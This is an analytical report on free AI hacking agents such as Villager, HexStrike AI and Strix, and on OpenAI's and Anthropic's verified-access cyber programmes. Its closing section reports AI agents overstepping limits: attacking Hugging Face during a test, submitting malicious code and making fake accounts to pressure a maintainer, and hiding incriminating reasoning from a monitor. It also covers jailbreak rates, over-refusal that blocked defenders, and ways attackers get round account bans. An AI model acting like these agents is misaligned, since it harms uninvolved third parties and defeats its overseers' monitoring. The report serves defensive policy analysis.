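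HexStrike AI, developed by Muhammad Osama, has been on GitHub since 10 July 2025. It connects a model the user already has, such as Claude or GPT, to a browser and more than 150 security tools, including ZAP and sqlmap. Its documentation advertises a 98.7% detection rate but does not describe any test that produced it.

Strix is the closest of the three to the browser agent of Pasupuleti and colleagues. The user names a target, chooses a hosted or local model, and can add instructions in plain English. One sample instruction is to focus on business rules and on the type of flaw that exposes another user's invoice. Strix then tries to prove each flaw by exploiting it. Its developers also sell a hosted version.

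| | Villager | HexStrike AI | Strix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | DeepSeek | Any compatible model the user connects | Hosted or local, as the user chooses |
| Controls a browser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Not covered by Regalado and Rousseau | MIT, according to its documentation | Apache 2.0 |
| Terms on permission | None described | A list of allowed and forbidden uses | A one-line warning |

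HexStrike AI's list allows penetration tests with written authorisation and bug-bounty work within a programme's rules, and forbids unauthorised testing and data theft. Strix tells users to test only applications they own or have permission to test. Neither project's documentation describes any check, so both rely on users' promises, as ZAP does.

The promises aren't part of the licences either. The MIT and Apache licences allow almost any use, as Metasploit's does, so someone who attacks a stranger's website with Strix breaks the law but probably not the licence. The Apache licence carries over to modified copies such as sequring's *Strix*. HexStrike AI's legal position is less clear, because Joshua Berkowitz found no licence file in the project and advised readers to check before redistributing it. The missing file might make a careful company hesitate, but it won't deter criminals.

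### How many people use them

Regalado and Rousseau counted 10,030 downloads of Villager in its first seven weeks, and The Hacker News, a security news site, reported nearly 11,000. The number of users is probably much smaller, because one person can install a package several times and automated services that copy or inspect new packages add to the count. Villager had about 70 downloads a day during the investigation, compared with an average of about 200 a day since its release, so a large share of the downloads must have come soon after release.

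The other two projects have larger followings, going by the "stars" with which GitHub users bookmark a project. According to the software index ecosyste.ms, HexStrike AI had 6,161 stars in January 2026 and Strix had 20,060 by June. Most of the users who starred them are presumably curious or work in security. Stars don't measure how many people have run the software or against whom.

Regalado and Rousseau also say that Villager is in active use, citing copies found on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. An upload shows only that somebody had a copy, and it may well have been a defender. They name no victim. Their employer, Straiker, sells protection for AI agents, and they call Villager the successor to Cobalt Strike. That is a forecast, though the worry is reasonable, since criminals had to find cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and can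 get Villager for free.

### HexStrike AI and the Citrix flaws

On 26 August 2025 Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that many companies use to manage access to their networks. Attackers were already exploiting one of them. The security company Check Point then found people on criminal forums discussing how to use HexStrike AI against the flaws. One person, posting in Russian, claimed to have succeeded. Some users published lists of systems that the tool had marked as vulnerable and offered them for sale.

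Check Point did not confirm any break-in that used HexStrike AI. Attackers did break into systems through NetScaler, and people did discuss HexStrike AI on forums, but only the attackers' own claims connect the two. Check Point's summary made them easy to confuse by mentioning both in one sentence.

Other accounts made stronger claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* opens by saying the tool is "already being abused", then describes forum chatter. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that says the tool caused "real-world security breaches". The database therefore classifies the episode as an incident, in which harm has occurred, rather than a hazard. The Hacker News wrote more cautiously that attackers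 were attempting to use the tool.

Two other details of Check Point's account call for caution, and the company sells defences against attacks like these. It says that the discussion began within hours of HexStrike AI's release, but the project had been on GitHub for almost seven weeks when Citrix disclosed the flaws. Check Point may have meant a newer version. It also reports attackers' claims that the tool cut exploitation from days to under ten minutes, but later says only that an attacker can *initiate* the task in that time, which is a much weaker claim.

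### Attacks that investigators traced

The best evidence that attackers have used HexStrike AI and Strix comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026). It describes a group with suspected links to China that deployed both tools against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group used HexStrike AI to map the targets and Strix to find and confirm weaknesses. Google doesn't say that the group got in. Google sells security services, but it investigated this case itself rather than relying on boasts from a forum.

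The same report describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day vulnerability that Google believes they found with AI. This case is arguably more serious, but Google doesn't connect it with HexStrike AI or Strix.

A fourth free tool, CyberStrikeAI, has been linked to much greater damage, but on weaker evidence. It appeared on GitHub in November 2025 and combines a language model with more than 100 security tools. According to The Hacker News (2026), Amazon found that an attacker using Claude and DeepSeek had compromised over 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* then showed that a server Amazon had linked to the attacker was running CyberStrikeAI and had exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices. The Hacker News concluded that the attacker had used the tool in the attacks. That's plausible, but the server could have been running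 CyberStrikeAI while the attacker used other software to compromise the firewalls.

Team Cymru, which sells threat intelligence, found 21 servers running CyberStrikeAI over about five weeks and expects adoption to accelerate. By comparison, Spamhaus identified 1,110 Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2026, a low point for that tool. The two companies count differently, but CyberStrikeAI was clearly still rare. Some of the 21 servers may belong to authorised testers.

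Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed case on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking attacker sent instructions over the messaging app Telegram to an agent that combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, a free general-purpose framework. The agent then picked which flaws to look for, found possible targets and tried to break in. The session that Unit 42 recovered showed no sign of instructions after the first.

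All of the agent's own attempts failed. It first looked at 84 installations of one program and found one running a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. It then moved on to a program with 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form open to the public, and the forms the agent found required a login. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes, which seems exaggerated for a check of about 40 addresses.

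The same attacker did much better by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. AI may have helped a little with this, since there were signs that the attacker had used OpenAI's coding tool in folders where they developed exploits, but Unit 42 could not recover the logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* again blurs the distinction between the manual and AI-run attacks by opening with the attacker using language models to compromise systems.

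The agent also exposed the operation. In response to a command, it made the attacker's whole working folder public on the internet, which is how Unit 42 saw the session logs. Palo Alto Networks also sells defences, and it stresses in its report how narrowly the agent failed. But describing the failures does little to promote its products, which makes the account easier to believe.

| Case | What the evidence supports | Break-in by the agent? |
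| --- | --- | --- |
| Villager, 2025 | Downloads, and copies on VirusTotal | None reported |
| HexStrike AI, September 2025 | Discussion, scanning and claims of success | Claimed, not confirmed |
| HexStrike AI and Strix, May 2026 | Use against two organisations | None reported |
| CyberStrikeAI, early 2026 | Over 600 compromised firewalls, and the tool on a server linked to the attacker | Possible, but the tool's role is inferred |
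| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek, 2026 | Autonomous attempts at two kinds of target | No, the confirmed break-ins were manual |

These cases probably understate what attackers do with free agents, since most attackers don't publish their working folder.

### The framework and the model

Anyone who downloads Metasploit also gets its exploits, the code for breaking into systems. Strix supplies a browser, a terminal, security tools and instructions, but relies on a language model to choose what to try and interpret the results. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, one agent program exploited most of the flaws when run with GPT-4 and none when run with any other model tested.

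The free downloads do supply some of the attack skill. Villager comes with a database of 4,201 prompts, and Zhu and colleagues' agents needed the documents they were given to do well. Google also saw attackers experiment with a free collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, packaged to steer a model towards flaws in a program's logic. Files like these are as hard to withdraw as Metasploit, and they may make a weaker model more useful, though Google doesn't measure by how much.

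How much the model's supplier can stop depends mainly on where the model runs:

| What the model's supplier can do | Model on the supplier's servers | Open-weight model on the user's machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse a request | At every turn, with rules it can update | Only through refusals it trained in before release, which users may be able to remove |
| See what the agent is doing | Yes, as far as the requests reveal it | No |
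| Cut off a user | Yes, by closing the account | No, because there is no account |
| Withdraw the model | Yes, for everyone | No, because existing copies keep working |

The attacker in Unit 42's case dealt with both kinds of supplier. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its policies. After repeated attempts, the company disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker, before Unit 42 had shared its findings. The attacker seems to have used Anthropic's coding tool only to test the connection. They used DeepSeek for the autonomous attacks, and Unit 42 thinks the Western companies' controls probably led them to do so. This fits the evidence, though DeepSeek may simply have been cheaper or easier to reach from China.

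DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but this attacker used the company's own hosted service. DeepSeek could therefore have refused the requests or closed the account, just as OpenAI did. Attackers can run an open-weight model themselves, but many will still rent it because a large one needs expensive hardware. If DeepSeek had cut this attacker off, they could have switched to another company that hosts the same model or paid for the hardware, which would have taken some time and money. A refusal from OpenAI also deprives an attacker of whatever advantage OpenAI's model has over the best open-weight one, so it matters more when that gap is wide.

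Attackers can also get around the controls on hosted models. Google disables accounts it catches misusing its Gemini models, but it has seen groups linked to China set up accounts in bulk, pool them and send requests through intermediaries that hide who is asking. Closing one account therefore achieves little. Google suggests that model companies look for the network traces of these intermediaries, and the account checks that some companies now require should make bulk registration harder.

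Refusals can also block defenders. When an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the defenders used a Chinese model to analyse the attack. According to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, safeguards had prevented them from using OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models. The attacker in Unit 42's case and the defenders at Hugging Face both used Chinese models partly or wholly because American ones refused to help.

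### What PyPI and GitHub did

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project, which marks it as potentially harmful and stops people from installing it easily. PyPI's example is a package whose maintainer had hidden code in it that steals data from whoever installs it. Quarantine less obviously applies to Villager, which does what its user asks and attacks somebody else. There seem to be no reports that PyPI quarantined or removed Villager.

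GitHub's policy of explicitly permitting dual-use security tools and research grew out of a dispute. In 2021 it took down exploit code for flaws under active attack, saying that its policies did not allow such code. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* recounts that critics suspected GitHub of acting for its owner, Microsoft. GitHub asked security researchers for comments and published the new policy that June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

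GitHub's current rule forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by delivering malware or running a command-and-control server. It allows exploit code published for research. If attackers are actively and widely abusing a dual-use project, GitHub may require visitors to log in before they can see it. Removal is a "last resort", according to The Hacker News (2021), and GitHub tries to contact the project's owner about any restriction.

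HexStrike AI was still on GitHub in January 2026, four months after the reports about Citrix, and Strix was still there in June, a month after Google's report. This looks consistent with the rule, since a few forum threads and one investigated group hardly amount to widespread abuse. Security professionals also kept treating HexStrike AI as an ordinary tool. For example, Kali Linux added it to its package library in release 2025.4, a few months after the forum posts.

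Stricter action would probably have achieved little. A GitHub account is free, so a login requirement would leave a record of visitors but turn few away. By the dates of those counts, GitHub users had made 1,390 copies of HexStrike AI and 2,105 of Strix. GitHub could delete the copies on its own site, but not those on other sites or on people's computers. Removing every attack agent would not have stopped the attacker in Unit 42's case, who used a general-purpose framework that GitHub would have even less reason to take down.

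## Verified access to the most capable cyber models at OpenAI and Anthropic

Strix and HexStrike AI depend on the language model behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the strongest models, give ordinary customers versions that refuse much offensive security work, and lift some of these limits for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Fortra vets buyers of Cobalt Strike in a similar way, but an AI company can also keep checking requests after it approves a customer.

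### OpenAI's programme from February to November 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable cyber model at the time. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), approved users still could not steal data, create malware or carry out unauthorised tests.

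In April OpenAI added more tiers and set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Customers in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In May OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

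OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced the current names, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and is meant for penetration tests and exploit development.

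GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It planned to limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to Daybreak Blue.

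By the end of November that extension was only partial. OpenAI's terms at that point, simplified, were:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper general model | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
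| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

An individual with Blue approval can therefore use Astra, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. The best model that refuses them less often than other users is GPT-6 Sol or an older model.

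### What OpenAI checks

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check through Persona, an identity-verification company, followed by OpenAI's own review. OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security experience and planned work, and a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

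Approved customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for others. The terms rely on the customer's word for this and describe no technical check of who controls the target, such as the one AWS requires. A verified penetration tester could therefore still point the model at a stranger's website.

Security companies can use the models for their own clients through a separate partner programme. The partner keeps the access and agrees the limits of each test with the client, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Small organisations can therefore get some benefit from Red without passing the checks themselves, although they have to find a partner and presumably pay for its services.

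### The layers between a request and an answer

Identity checks are only one layer of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes several others:

- **Trained refusal.** OpenAI trains the model to decline forbidden requests. Some of the training takes place in simulated computer environments, so that the model learns to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.
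- **Classifiers.** A fast program scans every conversation for cyber content and passes anything relevant to a slower model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's policy and can block it. In higher-risk uses, another classifier examines patterns inside the model while it is writing. If they suggest a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a second check has finished.
- **Account risk.** OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly approach the limits, for example by trying to chain exploits. It can move them to a stricter setting in which the model refuses most dual-use work, and it monitors high-risk users across conversations. It can also suspend them.
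- **Identity checks.** Approval relaxes some of the other layers for a particular customer, but OpenAI continues to monitor the work and to block the most dangerous requests.

A fifth layer, which looks for harmful actions that the user never requested, deals with a different problem and comes up again below.

The layers make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A classifier can detect an exploit but not whether the person requesting it works for the website's owner. An identity check gives some evidence about the person but none about the current request. Account monitoring can catch somebody who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, unless they spread the pieces over several accounts.

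OpenAI measured how much Daybreak Blue changes in practice. The figures show the share of test requests that each model completed, first with standard safeguards and then with Blue:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% → 90% | 2.4% → 92% |
| Simulate an attacker in an authorised test | 8% → 66% | 7.4% → 76.9% |
| Advanced requests, such as chained exploits | 1.5% → 2.0% | 3.5% with Blue |

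GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0% of the advanced requests. So approval makes a large difference, and Blue and Red are separate permissions in practice. The figures for Astra apply only where OpenAI allows Blue to reduce its refusals.

"Try accessing another user's invoice" is hard to place on this scale. It needs no exploit code, and a model might treat it as ordinary website testing. But OpenAI lists tests of live systems as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol may refuse even with Blue, and reserves authorised penetration testing for Red. A bug-bounty researcher working alone can't apply for Red, even if the website's owner has invited the test.

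### What a 91.5% refusal rate can show

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help it would normally refuse. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9% to 64.1%), a statistically significant difference.

Part of the improvement is due to the choice of prompts, though. OpenAI had other models write them, with instructions to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore bound to do badly, and prompts written specifically against Astra would probably succeed more often. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise its training examples, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. That makes the improvement more convincing, but the test still isn't a forecast of how well future attackers will do.

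The other 8.5% of the prompts got unsafe help from the model. The width of the intervals suggests a test of somewhat under 400 prompts, which would make about 30 successes. It would be a mistake to conclude that 8.5% of criminals will get what they want, because:

- OpenAI tested the model without its production classifiers, which might have blocked many of the 30 answers.
- The prompts were unusually hard, whereas a typical criminal may write worse ones or copy one that OpenAI has already dealt with.
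- A success means that the answer was unsafe, but it may have covered only a small part of an attack.

The real risk could also be higher, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one prompt will often refuse similar ones, and a run of refusals may draw attention to the account. But the calculation shows why blocking 91.5% of attempts is not enough for a model rated Critical. The test also doesn't cover attackers who avoid jailbreaks by asking for one permissible step at a time.

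Tests of the whole system are more relevant, and they went better. OpenAI tried known cyber jailbreaks, with systematic variations, on a benchmark of exploit development, and none produced a working exploit. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. Its testers could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't, so the same weaknesses should be harder for an ordinary attacker to find. Still, OpenAI expects that some widely reusable jailbreaks will always exist.

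The cheaper models in the family are easier to trick. GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber prompts. OpenAI rates it one level below Critical, so successfully jailbreaking it should be less useful to an attacker.

### Anthropic's route from a partner list to applications

Anthropic began with a much smaller group, limiting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the partners in Project Glasswing, organisations it had selected to secure important software.

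On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to users who already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers and promised a broader programme later. The two products cost the same, so access to Mythos 5 depended on Anthropic's approval rather than on price. Three days after the release, the US export order took both models offline until the end of the month.

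Fable 5 passes flagged requests about cyber security, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of just refusing them, according to The Hacker News (2026). A defender whose request is flagged by mistake may still get a usable answer, and so may an attacker, but the answer comes from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives Anthropic's estimate that Fable 5 reroutes fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with security, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a security tester would be rerouted. If 4% of all sessions were for security testing and Fable 5 rerouted every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

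Professionals can apply to Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program for fewer interruptions. An earlier version had a single level of access and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. By October Anthropic had replaced it with three tiers, which also cover Claude Mythos 5.1. About six months earlier, only chosen partners could use Mythos models. Organisations that use Anthropic's developer platform or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Customers on smaller plans, including individual plans, can apply only for the tier called Defense Access.

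People don't need approval to look for flaws in their own source code, fix known problems or sort security alerts. But Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works. Some requests stay blocked for everybody. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in a letter of 2 September that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever the customer's status in the programme. It also directed the customer to a form for reporting legitimate work that the safeguards had blocked.

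Both companies want to keep records of what approved users do. The earlier version of Anthropic's programme required customers to let the company retain their data, and Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models for customers who wanted it to store nothing. Penetration testers therefore have to decide whether a better model is worth letting its supplier keep a record of their work.

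### Why the companies check people at all

The best argument for verification is that a request's wording often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's example in February was "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might send in order to fix the flaws and an attacker might send with somebody else's code. If the model can judge only the request, it has to refuse both or help both.

A defender may next need a working exploit to convince a colleague that a flaw is urgent, and an intruder needs one too. With standard safeguards, Astra completes only 2.4% of requests for working exploits, which protects the public from some attackers but makes the model nearly useless for this part of a defender's job. Verification lets OpenAI raise the figure to 92% for approved customers only.

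People whom Rapid7 turned away could still download the free Metasploit Framework, but people whom OpenAI refuses can't download Astra. They can use Astra with standard safeguards or an open-weight model, but they will be worse off than approved customers as long as the best open-weight models are less capable than Astra. OpenAI can also withdraw its approval if a customer turns out to be a criminal.

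Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many approved users later misuse the models, or how often verification has stopped an attack. The argument for these programmes is therefore based mostly on how they are expected to work.

### Friction for defenders

OpenAI acknowledges that its system-level safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates at all the leading companies. In the clearest example of the harm, defenders at Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese model during an incident.

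Approval has not always solved the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for vetted professionals, completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers complained. Its successor completed 95.0%, which suggests that OpenAI responded to the complaints. But only organisations that have passed the strictest checks can use the newer model, so the improvement won't reach most defenders.

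The checks also take work, and they can go wrong. OpenAI apologised for an error that disrupted some users' access, then asked them to verify their identity again under the current rules, with no guarantee that they would regain it. Unlike a large bank, which can assign someone to deal with this, a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may give up.

OpenAI is trying to reach such people. On its *Daybreak* page, it offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. The subsidy helps with the price, but for many of them the obstacle may be the time it takes to apply and set everything up.

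### Private companies as gatekeepers

In April, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria that it could apply automatically, such as identity checks.

OpenAI's later rules are hard to reconcile with this. An identity check is objective, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judgement and probably favours large, well-known organisations. The company closed Red to individual applicants and added a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk, although honest defenders there have as much to protect as those elsewhere.

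OpenAI could reasonably reply that Astra is far more dangerous than the models it had in April. Somebody also has to decide who gets access, and the alternatives have problems too. The US export order in June, for example, took two Anthropic models away from everybody. But a government order can at least be challenged in court, while a bug-bounty researcher whom OpenAI and Anthropic both reject has few options besides using a weaker model. It would help if the companies published their rejection rates and let an outside body review disputed cases.

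### Stolen keys

Programs connect to a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the customer's account. A thief who copies the key can send requests as that customer without an identity check.

Criminals already collect these keys on a large scale. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes Bissa Scanner, an attack platform with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator searched victims' configuration files for keys to AI services, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's. Check Point believes the thieves intended to use the keys in attacks that investigators would trace to the real account holders. Someone with many keys can also switch to another when a company cancels one.

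Check Point doesn't report that anyone has stolen a key with verified access. Such a key would be worth much more than an ordinary one because it would come with fewer refusals and a good reputation. OpenAI lists compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for.

OpenAI requires individuals to use physical security keys, which protect the login, but someone with a stolen API key doesn't need to log in. Two other controls help more against this kind of theft. Daybreak is off by default, and an organisation has to turn it on for particular projects, so a key from any other project gives access only under the standard safeguards. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key won't work from the thief's own computer. A thief who has broken into the customer's network could still send requests from there.

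A stolen key is the nearest equivalent to a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, but OpenAI can cancel the key as soon as it notices the theft. The theft may be difficult to notice if the key belongs to a penetration tester, whose normal requests already look like attacks.

### Open-weight models some months behind

Verification can't control models that people run themselves. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with cyber capability, some open-weight, would soon be widely available. Check Point found forum users recommending self-hosted models to avoid monitoring, though others thought commercial models were still the better choice.

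The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. If that gap persists, verified access will delay attackers rather than stop them, much as Tenable's seven-day delay on new Nessus checks did. But Tenable's delay also applied to defenders who didn't pay, whereas verified access is meant to give defenders the stronger tool first.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders fix in the meantime. OpenAI's project to help open-source software had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Some of the issues may be harmless or duplicates, and one patch may fix several. Even so, the project was finding problems considerably faster than maintainers were accepting repairs, so many of the flaws may still be unfixed when open-weight models catch up.

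### Agents that leave their authorised scope

Buyer screening assumes that the danger comes from the buyer. In 2026 two agents attacked real third parties although nobody had asked them to.

The first incident involved an OpenAI model taking a test called ExploitGym, in which agents have to turn known flaws into working exploits. During the test, agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and isolated its test systems more strictly. The company believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident.

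The second happened in July, when the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person.

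Unlike SATAN in its exploratory mode, these agents chose their own targets and methods. Checking the customer's identity would have made no difference, because both testers were the kind of user that verification is meant to admit.

OpenAI then tested models with the same kind of temptation, giving them very hard ExploitGym tasks and planting an easier target in the surrounding system, outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and doesn't prove that Astra will stay within every limit.

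The results were less reassuring in the AI Security Institute's own simulation, which put Astra in difficult security tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but 2 in 500 is still too many for a company that runs thousands of tests. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which it was, so it could behave better or worse on a real network.

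Verified access may even increase this risk. Both incidents happened without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, and approved customers apply for reduced safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from their own behaviour as well as from misuse.

For Astra, OpenAI has added a monitor that checks the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs while the agent is working, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. For certain kinds of API request, it can only send an alert. Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. That monitor missed some of the attacks, while one that could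 also see Astra's actions caught them all.

OpenAI leaves much of the remaining protection to its customers. It advises them to run security work in an isolated environment with no open internet access, specify which systems the agent may touch, and enforce those limits with technical permissions. This setup resembles the network-level block that AWS builds into its own testing agent, except that each Daybreak customer has to set it up and maintain it.
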